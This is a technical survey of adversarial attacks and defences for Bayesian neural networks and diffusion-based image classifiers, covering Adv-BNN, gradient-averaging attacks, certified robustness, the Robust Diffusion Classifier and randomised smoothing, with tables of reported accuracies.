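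−E_y [ E_θ[∇p(y|x′, θ)] / E_θ[p(y|x′, θ)] ]

with y drawn from π_A and θ from the posterior. If π_A puts all its probability on one label, this is the gradient of the loss of the mean, aimed at a label of the attacker's choice. The ratio is hard to estimate from a few samples. With one sample it becomes ∇p/p, and the attack falls back to the mean of the losses. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by starting from a small-sample estimate and adding randomly chosen corrections, each the difference between an estimate and a cruder one from half as many samples. On average the corrections add up to the exact gradient.

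They tested both kinds on a small BNN with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST by variational inference. The foreign images were letters from A to J. An L2 change of 0.5, a third of the budget Schott and colleagues had used to compare their models, sharply raised the entropy of digits. The same budget nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Feng and colleagues had altered only the foreign images, but here it was easier to raise the entropy of the valid images than to lower that of the foreign ones.

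The regression tests show how an attacker could benefit from changing a BNN's predictive distribution. In one, a winery reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a BNN to predict quality. Changing the measurements by 0.7 in L2 norm raised the predicted probability that the wine scores above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9. The network had a single hidden layer of three units, so the example illustrates the method more than it measures the risk for larger models.

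The attack could not always raise uncertainty. In a linear regression with two inputs and plenty of training data, Arce and colleagues expected it to have little effect, because most of the uncertainty was noise in the outcome, which moving the input cannot change. With only ten training points, the attack raised uncertainty by pushing inputs away from the data. For a point in the middle of the data, even a change of 1 did not raise the variance to the target of four times its original value.

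Feng and colleagues had left open how well BNNs withstand an attacker who cannot sample from the posterior. Arce and colleagues tested this on the wine network. An attacker who had the data but not the architecture did almost as well as one with full access. With a third of the training data, the attacker missed the target prediction of 3 by 0.73 on average at a budget of 0.5. With the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, the miss was 0.43, and with the seven least informative it was 1.36.

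Later the same year, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, took these attacks and PGD+ as evidence that Bayesian models are not robust by default. They argue that Bayesian models give an attacker more targets than ordinary models, because the attacker can distort the whole predictive distribution as well as the point prediction. They therefore include the attacker in the probability model, during training or at test time, instead of relying on the posterior alone.

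## 2018–2025: Bayesian neural networks trained or certified for robustness

Feng and colleagues broke BNNs that had been trained on unaltered images and were claimed to be inherently robust. Other researchers have made a more modest claim, that a BNN trained explicitly for robustness is more robust than an ordinary network trained the same way. Testing this claim requires a well-tuned ordinary network for comparison and an attack suited to a randomised model. Several of the published gains were measured without one or the other.

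### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined variational inference with adversarial training. Each weight has its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Ordinary variational inference maximises the ELBO, which rewards weights that explain the training labels and penalises distributions far from the prior. Adv-BNN computes the first part on attacked images:

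maximise Σᵢ min over δ within the budget of E_w[log p(yᵢ|xᵢ + δ, w)] − α · KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)]

Here q(w) is the learned distribution over weights and p(w) is a Gaussian prior. The minimum is taken outside the average, so one perturbation has to work against many sampled networks at once. Liu and colleagues allowed α to be below 1, because the full penalty could be too strong for a large model or a small data set. An α below 1 gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does, which makes the learned distribution narrower than a true posterior.

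Liu and colleagues tested the method with PGD under L∞ budgets. ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images.

| Data set | Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet-143 | none | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
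| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

They also found that a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended network. The two networks shared weaknesses, since adversarial images built on one did about 85% as much damage to the other as images built directly on the target.

Their PGD attack drew one new set of weights at each step. They expected the gradient noise to cancel over many steps, and reported that accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps to 1,000.

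### Zimmermann's comment

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, argued that the attack used to evaluate Adv-BNN was too weak. He averaged the gradient over several draws of the weights before each attack step, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does.

Taking more steps is a poor substitute for averaging gradients over weight draws, because PGD usually keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is 0.1 and the random weights add noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time, so the pixel's value keeps moving back and forth within the perturbation budget, even after 1,000 steps. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time.

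Zimmermann used the released models for STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in ten classes. He also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network. An ordinary network is not random, so attacking it does not require averaging.

| Network on STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as Liu and colleagues trained it | 63.2% | 27.4% | – | 7.0% | – |
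| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The original Adv-BNN was no more robust than the retuned ordinary network under the averaged attack, though it was six points more accurate on clean images. When trained on averaged attacks, it was ahead of the ordinary network by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 points at the larger one. Zimmermann thought the choice of hyperparameters could explain a gap of that size.

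Even these figures may overstate Adv-BNN's robustness, because Zimmermann's attack averaged the gradients of the separate losses. Feng and colleagues later showed that this is weaker than attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. However, problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from checking CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, where Liu and colleagues had reported their largest gains using the single-draw attack.

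### Diverse particles and information gain

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, blamed Adv-BNN's limits on its approximation to the posterior. A Gaussian for each weight covers the neighbourhood of one good solution, whereas the true posterior has many separate peaks. They used Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains n networks, called particles, in parallel:

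θᵢ ← θᵢ − step · Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ℓ(θⱼ) − (γ/n) ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

The kernel k is close to 1 for similar networks and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term lowers the loss ℓ on adversarial images, with similar networks sharing their gradients. The second term pushes the networks apart, and γ sets how strongly.

The other addition is a penalty on the loss:

L(x_adv) + λ · | IG(x) − IG(x_adv) |

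Information gain (IG) is the mutual information between label and weights, which the early detectors used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Doan and colleagues reasoned that a robust model should gain as much information from an attacked image as from the original. They proved that minimising the difference in information gain lets the risk on adversarial images approach the risk on clean ones, if the distributions of clean and attacked images are close enough.

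The penalty alone cannot prevent confident mistakes. If every particle classifies a clean image as a cat and its attacked copy as a dog, both with high confidence, the information gain is near zero for both images, and so is the penalty. Only the adversarial loss L(x_adv) discourages this outcome, so the robustness still has to come mainly from adversarial training.

Doan and colleagues reported robustness up to 20% better than that of adversarial training and Adv-BNN, under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They used Zimmermann's averaged attack, so the most obvious objection to Adv-BNN's evaluation does not apply to theirs. But this attack still averages the gradients of separate losses, a weakness that matters more here because SVGD is designed to make the networks differ. Since the set of networks is fixed, an attacker could instead compute the exact gradient of the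 averaged prediction's loss. Comparing several networks with one adversarially trained network also fails to separate the effect of a better posterior from the ordinary benefit of an ensemble.

### Limiting how far weights can amplify a change

The regulariser that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 does not need adversarial images. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a weight matrix is the most by which it can stretch any input. For a layer with random weights W and a common activation function such as ReLU, a perturbation ξ therefore changes the output by a limited amount on average:

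E‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖ ≤ E‖W‖₂ · ‖ξ‖

Estimating E‖W‖₂ by sampling is slow, so they derived an upper bound from the means M and standard deviations A of the weights. The bound is the sum of the spectral norm of M, the largest Euclidean norm of any row of A, the largest of any column, and the expected size of the largest random deviation, with a constant factor on the last three terms. They add the square of this bound for each layer to the variational loss. An epoch took 410 seconds with the bound, compared with 1,655 with sampling.

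The inequality is a weak guarantee against L∞ attacks. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 is an L2 change of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Three layers that each stretch their input by a factor of at most 2 could turn this into a change of as much as 67 at the output.

In the experiments the regulariser helped most where the baseline was poor. Without adversarial training, it raised a small Bayesian CNN's accuracy on MNIST under PGD from 36.5% to 49.2% at an L∞ budget of 0.08. Zhang and colleagues then added it to BNNs that they had adversarially trained with FGSM:

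| MNIST, PGD attack | Budget | Adversarially trained BNN | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.04 | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Fully connected network | 0.16 | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Fully connected network | 0.22 | 11.2% | 16.5% |
| CNN | 0.2 | 26.2% | 30.1% |
| CNN | 0.44 | 6.9% | 8.8% |

The CNN's gain of four points at 0.2 is about as large as the variation between three training runs. The baseline is also weak, since Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network kept over 89% accuracy at 0.3 after training on PGD images. The attack code contained the errors that Feng and colleagues later corrected, so the true figures are probably lower in both columns.

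Zhang and colleagues also showed that the regulariser reduces epistemic uncertainty, and they took the lower uncertainty on attacked images as further evidence of robustness. This inference holds only for images the network still classifies correctly. When the network misclassifies an image, lower uncertainty makes the mistake harder to detect.

### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate like the one for ABS can prove two different things about a BNN. One is probabilistic safety, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is right on the whole region around an image:

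P_safe(x) = Pr over θ [ network θ gives label y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The other guarantees the decision, meaning that the averaged prediction gives label y for every such x′. This certificate corresponds to robust accuracy, because users receive the decision.

P_safe and the robustness of the BNN's averaged prediction do not imply each other. Suppose there are two classes and P_safe is 0.6. If, at some x′, the safe networks give the right class a probability of 0.55 and the rest give it zero, the average is 0.33 and the BNN is wrong. Now suppose the BNN averages two equally weighted networks, and each gives the right class 0.45 at one weak spot and 0.95 everywhere else. If the weak spots are in different places, P_safe is zero, but the average never falls below 0.70.

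P_safe can be bounded from below by finding boxes of weights in which every network is safe. For example, suppose a single weight w has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the score w·x − 1 must stay positive for every x within ε of 1. With ε = 0.1, the lowest score in the box from w = 1.5 to 2.5 is 1.5 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.35, so the whole box is safe. It contains 95% of the posterior, so P_safe is at least 95%. With ε = 0.4, the same box is not safe, because 1.5 × 0.6 − 1 is negative. A box from 1.7 to 2.3 is still safe, but it contains only 77% of the posterior.

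The same boxes can certify the decision. If all networks in boxes holding 80% of the posterior give the right class a probability of at least 0.7 throughout the region, its average probability is at least 0.56, even if every other network gives it zero. With two classes, the averaged prediction is therefore correct throughout the region.

For a deep network, the lowest score has no simple formula. A constraint relaxation replaces the exact set of values that each layer can produce with a larger, simpler set, such as an interval for every unit, and passes it on to the next layer. The bound stays valid but loosens with depth, and the random weights widen the intervals further. A box of fixed width also holds less of the posterior as the number of weights grows. With 1,000 independent weights, a box that extends two standard deviations each way holds 0.954¹⁰⁰⁰ of the posterior, which is almost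 zero. To hold 90%, it must extend almost four standard deviations each way, or more than five with a million weights. A single box therefore gives a useful certificate only when the posterior is narrow, which means that its networks behave much alike.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, used such bounds in training. They changed the likelihood so that it scores weights by their worst-case performance in the region around each training image, which they estimated by constraint relaxation. Common approximate inference methods can then fit the posterior. Adv-BNN trains only on perturbations that an attack finds, whereas the relaxation covers every perturbation in the region but gives a pessimistic estimate.

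The certified radii are small. Doan and colleagues described the 2021 result as certifying robustness for small budgets, and Feng and colleagues expressed the same reservation about certified robustness in general. These certificates therefore do not contradict the near-zero accuracies in the re-test, which used the larger standard budgets and networks that had not been trained for robustness.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives a robust posterior from the loss under attack instead of the usual loss. It certifies this posterior with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a Bayesian predictor's expected loss on new data using its loss on the training data and the distance between posterior and prior. The certificate limits the average loss under attack over future inputs but does not prove that any particular input is safe. It covers linear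 regression, which is much simpler than deep image classification.

### A probability model of the attacker

Adversarial training assumes one worst-case attack, whereas a Bayesian can treat the attack as uncertain. *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) alternates between sampling weights given a perturbed data set and sampling a perturbed data set given the weights. Arce and colleagues showed in 2025 that no joint distribution has both steps as its conditionals, because a higher loss makes a pair of weights and data less probable in the learner's step but more probable in the attacker's. The algorithm may still work as a defence, but its samples do not come from a valid posterior.

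Their own unified framework describes the attacker by a stochastic channel p(x′|x, θ), the probability that an attacker who faces network θ turns image x into x′. Training then gives the posterior

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ E[p(yᵢ|x′, θ)], with x′ drawn from the channel

If the channel always returns the worst perturbation and a single best θ replaces the posterior, this becomes ordinary adversarial training. Suppose three equally likely perturbations give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives the network a score of 0.63, the mean, while adversarial training gives it 0.1, the lowest. In practice, Arce and colleagues optimise a lower bound that averages the logarithms of these probabilities. This is equivalent to a score of 0.43, so the bad case lowers the score more than it does in the exact formula.

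They trained small Bayesian CNNs on MNIST by variational inference, with several channels:

- **OS** takes one gradient step and adds Gaussian noise. OS50 does the same but leaves half of each batch clean.
- **MIX** adds only noise 40% of the time, and otherwise takes a one-step attack on one of three losses.
- **NN** uses a second network that learns to produce harmful perturbations. NN50 again keeps half of each batch clean.

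Two further defences work at test time and do not change training. They average the predictions for stored training images, weighting each image by the probability that the channel would have turned it into the input. The "online" version also gives more weight to the sampled networks that better explain the input.

| Accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
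| Undefended BNN | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training, one step | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| OS | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| OS50 | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| MIX | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| NN | 59% | 47% | 55% |
| NN50 | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Test-time defence, online | 89% | 81% | 84% |

PGD+ reduces accuracy less than PGD in every row, although Feng and colleagues designed it as the stronger attack on a detector. Arce and colleagues used 25 steps to reduce accuracy and 25 to raise entropy, whereas the original attack lowers entropy. Raising the entropy of a confidently misclassified digit moves it back towards the decision boundary, so some digits cross it and are classified correctly again. The PGD column is therefore the better guide to robust accuracy.

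The adversarial training baseline, like OS50, trained on one-step attacks. Training on multi-step PGD, the standard since 2017, would have made a stronger baseline. The baseline used differs from OS50 mainly in lacking the added noise, yet it kept 14% where OS50 kept 67%. The noise may have prevented the network from learning to resist only one exact step. All the networks were Bayesian, so the experiment tests the value of a random attacker during training but cannot show whether averaging over weights helps.

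MIX still made confident mistakes. Its average negative log-likelihood under PGD was 2.88, worse than the 2.30 of a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. It did better when Arce and colleagues mixed digits with clothing images, attacked both, and discarded the half of the images with the highest entropy. MIX and NN50 then had the highest accuracy on the rest at every attack strength.

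The 81% for the online test-time defence needs more scrutiny. The method resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a random subsample of 100 training images, and Schott and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier kept only 53% at a smaller L2 budget of 1.5. The random subsample also makes the gradient noisy, so PGD may have failed for the same reason Zimmermann found in Adv-BNN. The defence took about 2.5 seconds per digit, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary BNN prediction. MIX roughly doubled the time per training step but adds nothing to prediction time.

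## 2023–2026: Diffusion models used as classifiers

In 2023, researchers again claimed robustness for a classifier that had never trained on adversarial images, this time one built from a diffusion model. The Bayesian networks that best resisted attacks had trained on attacked or noisy images. The score-based classifier of 2021 also used a diffusion model, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Diffusion classifiers estimate likelihood differently, by averaging a prediction error over random noise, which smooths their output.

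### Classifying an image by predicting noise

In training, a diffusion model receives an image x mixed with Gaussian noise ε and has to predict the noise:

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

The noise level t usually runs from 1, where the image is almost clean, to T = 1,000, where it is almost entirely noise. The fixed numbers α_t and σ_t set how much of the image remains and how strong the noise is at each level. A class-conditional model also receives the image's label, which helps it separate the noise from the image.

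A diffusion classifier repeats this exercise at test time, once for every candidate label. It adds known noise to the input and measures how badly the network predicts that noise when given label y:

L(x, y) = E over t and ε of [ w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and w_t weights the noise levels. With suitable weights, −L(x, y) plus a small constant is the ELBO for log p(x|y). If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

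p(y|x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−L(x, c))

so the classifier picks the label with the lowest error. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, proved that this formula is exact if the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is zero for every class. A gap of the same size for every class would also do, because it would cancel, but nobody can check either condition on photographs. Diffusion models often train with every weight set to 1, and with those weights the error no longer gives a strict bound on the likelihood.

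In 2023, Alexander Li and colleagues and, separately, Clark and Jaini proposed using diffusion models for zero-shot classification, in which a text-to-image model sorts pictures into classes given only as captions. Chen and colleagues, who were interested in robustness, developed a similar classifier at the same time.

### Network evaluations per image

Each term in the average requires a separate run of a large network. Covering all 1,000 noise levels for every class takes 10,000 runs with ten classes and a million with 1,000 classes. The table shows how two shortcuts reduce the number of runs.

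| Network evaluations per image | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every noise level for every class | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25 samples per class, then 250 for the best five | 1,500 | 26,250 |
| One network that predicts the noise for all classes at once | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) attribute the two-stage procedure to Alexander Li and colleagues. Chen, Dong and colleagues built the all-class network, which they call multi-head diffusion, by widening the last layer of an ordinary diffusion model. On one consumer graphics card, 10,000 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image took 9.76 seconds, while an ordinary classifier took 0.01 seconds. At that speed, a million evaluations would take about 16 minutes.

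Using fewer noise samples makes the comparison between labels unreliable, because the error depends much more on the noise than on the label. Suppose "cat" has an error of 100 on an easy noise sample and 130 on a hard one, while "dog" has 102 and 133. If the classifier tests "cat" on the hard sample and "dog" on the easy one, it picks "dog". If it tests both on the same sample, it picks "cat" either way. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, found that sharing the noisy images between classes let them use as few as eight noise levels without losing accuracy.

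### Re-tests of diffusion purification

Chen and colleagues built their classifier partly because diffusion purification had failed. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. This is supposed to remove the adversarial perturbation as well, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%.

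Gradients were hard to compute in the original tests because an attacker has to pass the gradient back through about a hundred denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving another differential equation. Chen and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, so the gradient is exact. They ran 200 steps of PGD with a larger step size and averaged each gradient over ten random runs.

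This attack cut DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and from 80.60% to 75.59% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The purified images still showed the right kind of object, but enough of the perturbation remained to fool the ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues had raised the same objection to purification in 2018. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the purifier but replaced the ordinary classifier with a diffusion classifier, and accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. That 53.52% is nine points higher than the 44.53% above, though both are for DiffPure at the same budget, so the attack settings still matter a good deal.

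Exact gradients have since become easier to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) applies checkpointing to defences that purify with a diffusion model or an energy-based model. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 sampling steps. With checkpointing, memory use stayed constant however many steps the defence took, but the attack took twice as long. The paper concludes that a reliable evaluation needs exact gradients.

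### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

A plain diffusion classifier was not very robust in L∞. It classified 93.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 35.94% at a budget of 8/255. Chen and colleagues attributed this to inaccurate likelihoods around attacked images and added a step called likelihood maximisation, which changes the input before classifying it:

minimise E[ w_t · ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε‖² ] over x̂, subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ η

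The network receives no label because the true label is unknown. Lowering the error raises the ELBO for the image as a whole and should move the image back towards normal data. The procedure takes five gradient steps, each at one randomly chosen noise level. The limit η is 8/255, as large as the attacker's budget, so the procedure could in principle undo the whole perturbation. In tests on 100 images, a smaller η left some attacks in place, while a larger one reduced accuracy, probably because it moved images into other classes.

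The full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), combines likelihood maximisation with multi-head diffusion. It takes about 1,000 network evaluations and 1.43 seconds per image. The table compares RDC with other models on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Model | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
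| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Score-based classifier (2021) | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

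The adversarially trained networks in the table had also learned from images generated by a diffusion model. RDC beat the better of them by 4.77 percentage points under L∞ attacks, but the L2-trained network was ahead under L2 attacks. With 512 test images, a measured accuracy of 75.67% could be off by nearly four points in either direction, so RDC's L∞ lead is small relative to the uncertainty. RDC also led on CIFAR-100, by 53.12% to 42.67%, but that test used only 128 images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it led by less than two points.

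JEM's low score also casts doubt on the more encouraging results that its developers had reported in 2019.

Chen and colleagues also argued from theory that a better diffusion model would be more robust. They derived the diffusion model with the lowest possible error on a finite set of images. Used as a classifier, it labels an input by its distance to the stored images of each class, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and it had 100% robust accuracy. But they define this optimal model as one that fits both the training and test images. If the model has stored the original of every attacked image, a slightly altered input will almost always be closest to its own original. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model that has learned the true distribution of photographs would be robust, and Richardson and Weiss showed that such a model can be fragile.

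### How strong the attacks on RDC were

The main tests used AutoAttack, which combines several white-box and black-box attacks. Computing gradients through five steps of likelihood maximisation takes too much memory because it requires second derivatives of the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues therefore ran that stage normally on the forward pass but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues had used the same shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), to beat PixelDefend.

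| Test of RDC in L∞ at 8/255 | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with BPDA | 512 | 75.67% |
| Attack that also tries to keep the image's likelihood high | 512 | 77.54% |
| Attack that matches the class scores of a clean image from another class | 512 | 90.04% |
| BPDA, one step of likelihood maximisation | 512 | 69.92% |
| Exact gradient, one step of likelihood maximisation | 512 | 69.53% |
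| BPDA, gradients averaged over 1, 5 or 10 runs | 64 | 68.75% each time |

The strongest evidence for RDC is that attacks with exact gradients did hardly any better than BPDA, differing by two images out of 512. Repeatedly computed gradients also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%, so RDC's randomness doesn't scramble gradients as randomness did in deep Bayes. When Chen and colleagues trained the multi-head network with an ordinary classification loss instead of the diffusion loss, it reached 82.48% accuracy on clean images but 0% under attack. The attack can therefore defeat a network of this design, and the robustness seems to come from training it to remove noise.

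Two other results in the paper are less reassuring because the attacks may have failed to optimise their objectives. Accuracy under the score-matching attack, modelled on the one that Tramèr and colleagues used against deep Bayes, was slightly higher than the 89.85% on clean images, and StAdv did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not follow up with stronger versions of either attack. RDC's claimed advantage across all three kinds of attack also depends heavily on StAdv, because the adversarially trained networks fell below 6% accuracy under it.

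The attack on likelihood has a similar problem. It tried three weights for the likelihood penalty, including zero, and counted an image as a success if any of the three fooled the classifier. With a weight of zero this is close to an ordinary attack, so it should not have done much worse than the ordinary BPDA test, but it fooled the classifier on about ten fewer images.

Likelihood maximisation is the most doubtful part of RDC. One version averaged the error over all 1,000 noise levels at each step, while another used a single random level, which gives the same error on average. Followed by an ordinary classifier, the averaging version had 2.34% robust accuracy and the random-level version had 71.68%. Chen and colleagues say that the randomness smooths away the small regions where adversarial examples lie, and that they allowed for it in their tests by averaging gradients over 100 runs.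 But the higher accuracy could also mean that BPDA fails to follow the random steps. Only the one-step version was attacked with exact gradients, and it was already six points less accurate under attack than the five-step version. A full test would attack all five steps with exact gradients, averaged over many runs, but at 1.43 seconds per classification, even 1,000 queries take about 24 minutes per image.

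No independent adaptive attack on RDC seems to have appeared on arXiv by October 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. RDC uses both randomness and optimisation at test time, and the RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that use either. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench does this because adaptive attacks often break such models and evaluating them carefully takes much more work.

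Results for another diffusion classifier show how misleading AutoAttack, a standard benchmark, can be for such models. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) turned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion into a CIFAR-10 classifier and reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 79.52% at an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 81.18% at an L2 budget of 0.05. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 2.8, which is 55 times the L2 budget. Accuracy was still less than two points lower at the L∞ budget, which suggests that AutoAttack was barely working.

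### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

A certificate would settle some of these doubts, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually with its input, however irregular the network is.

This is possible because the network receives only noisy versions of the image, never the image itself. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, the noisy versions of the original and altered images have almost the same distribution. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 that the network computes from them can then differ by at most 0.08. With a noise level of 0.1, the two distributions hardly overlap and the limit rises to 0.99, which gives almost no protection. The bound therefore depends on how much weight the classifier puts on low noise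 levels.

Adding up the limits over all noise levels gives a Lipschitz constant, the most a class probability can change per unit of L2 distance. The constant hardly depends on the number of pixels, partly because the formula divides the prediction error by that number. This division does not change the predicted label, but it shrinks the differences between the class scores. The resulting certified radius cannot exceed 0.39, and the average on real images was 0.156. The theorem covers the plain diffusion classifier but not RDC, which adds likelihood maximisation.

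Larger radii come from randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of strength σ and returns the most common label. If the true label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label at most p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The shares are estimates from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

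Most classifiers do badly on very noisy images, but diffusion models are trained on them. Chen and colleagues derived a new evidence lower bound (ELBO) for an image that already contains noise of strength σ, using only the noise levels above it. Using this bound directly gave 77.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 but only 35.7% at 0.75. Their better version first removes the noise from the image without using a label, then adds more noise and checks which label brings the network's output closest to that clean image. This takes one extra network evaluation and works like averaging many runs of the direct method.

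The table gives certified accuracy on 512 images from each data set. DensePure, the previous leader on CIFAR-10, removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier.

| Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
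| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, diffusion classifier | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |

The certified 70.7% at an L2 radius of 0.5 is a stronger result than the 82.03% that RDC kept at the same budget, because no future attack can lower it. But it doesn't support RDC's L∞ claim. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an L2 change of 1.74, well beyond any radius in the table, and an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

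The certificates also require a lot of computation. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image means running the network on 10,000 noisy copies, at up to 1,000 noise levels, for each of ten classes. That is up to 100 million evaluations, although the paper states a billion. At the speed measured for the 2023 classifier, 100 million evaluations would take about 27 hours on one graphics card. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 copies and first discarded unlikely classes with a quick estimate.

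### Autoregressive classifiers and shortcut features

Autoregressive image models offer another way to reduce computation. They turn an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict each part from the earlier parts, so one pass through the network gives an exact likelihood for the tokens under one class. Chen, Inouye and Gao built a classifier from a model that predicts the image at a series of scales, from low resolution to high. The first five scales contain only 55 of the 680 tokens but are enough to rule out most classes. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy while using 89 times less computation.

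This classifier would be awkward to test against adversarial examples. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added a little noise to an image's features, 69% of the tokens changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably, although people could hardly see a difference. They therefore average the likelihood over several noisy versions, which raises accuracy. The step that assigns tokens has no useful derivative, so an attacker would have to replace it with a differentiable approximation, as BPDA does. Chen, Inouye and Gao did not find the robustness to distribution shift that others had reported for diffusion classifiers, so that advantage may not extend to all generative classifiers.

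Robustness to distribution shift is a different property from adversarial robustness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trained diffusion classifiers and tested them on data where a misleading feature predicts the label in training. In CelebA, few blond people are men, so a classifier can learn to predict hair colour from gender and then do badly on blond men. On Waterbirds, a bird data set with a similar shortcut, the diffusion classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary network. On tissue images from a hospital outside the training set, its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. On CelebA it did only half a percentage point better than the best discriminative method.

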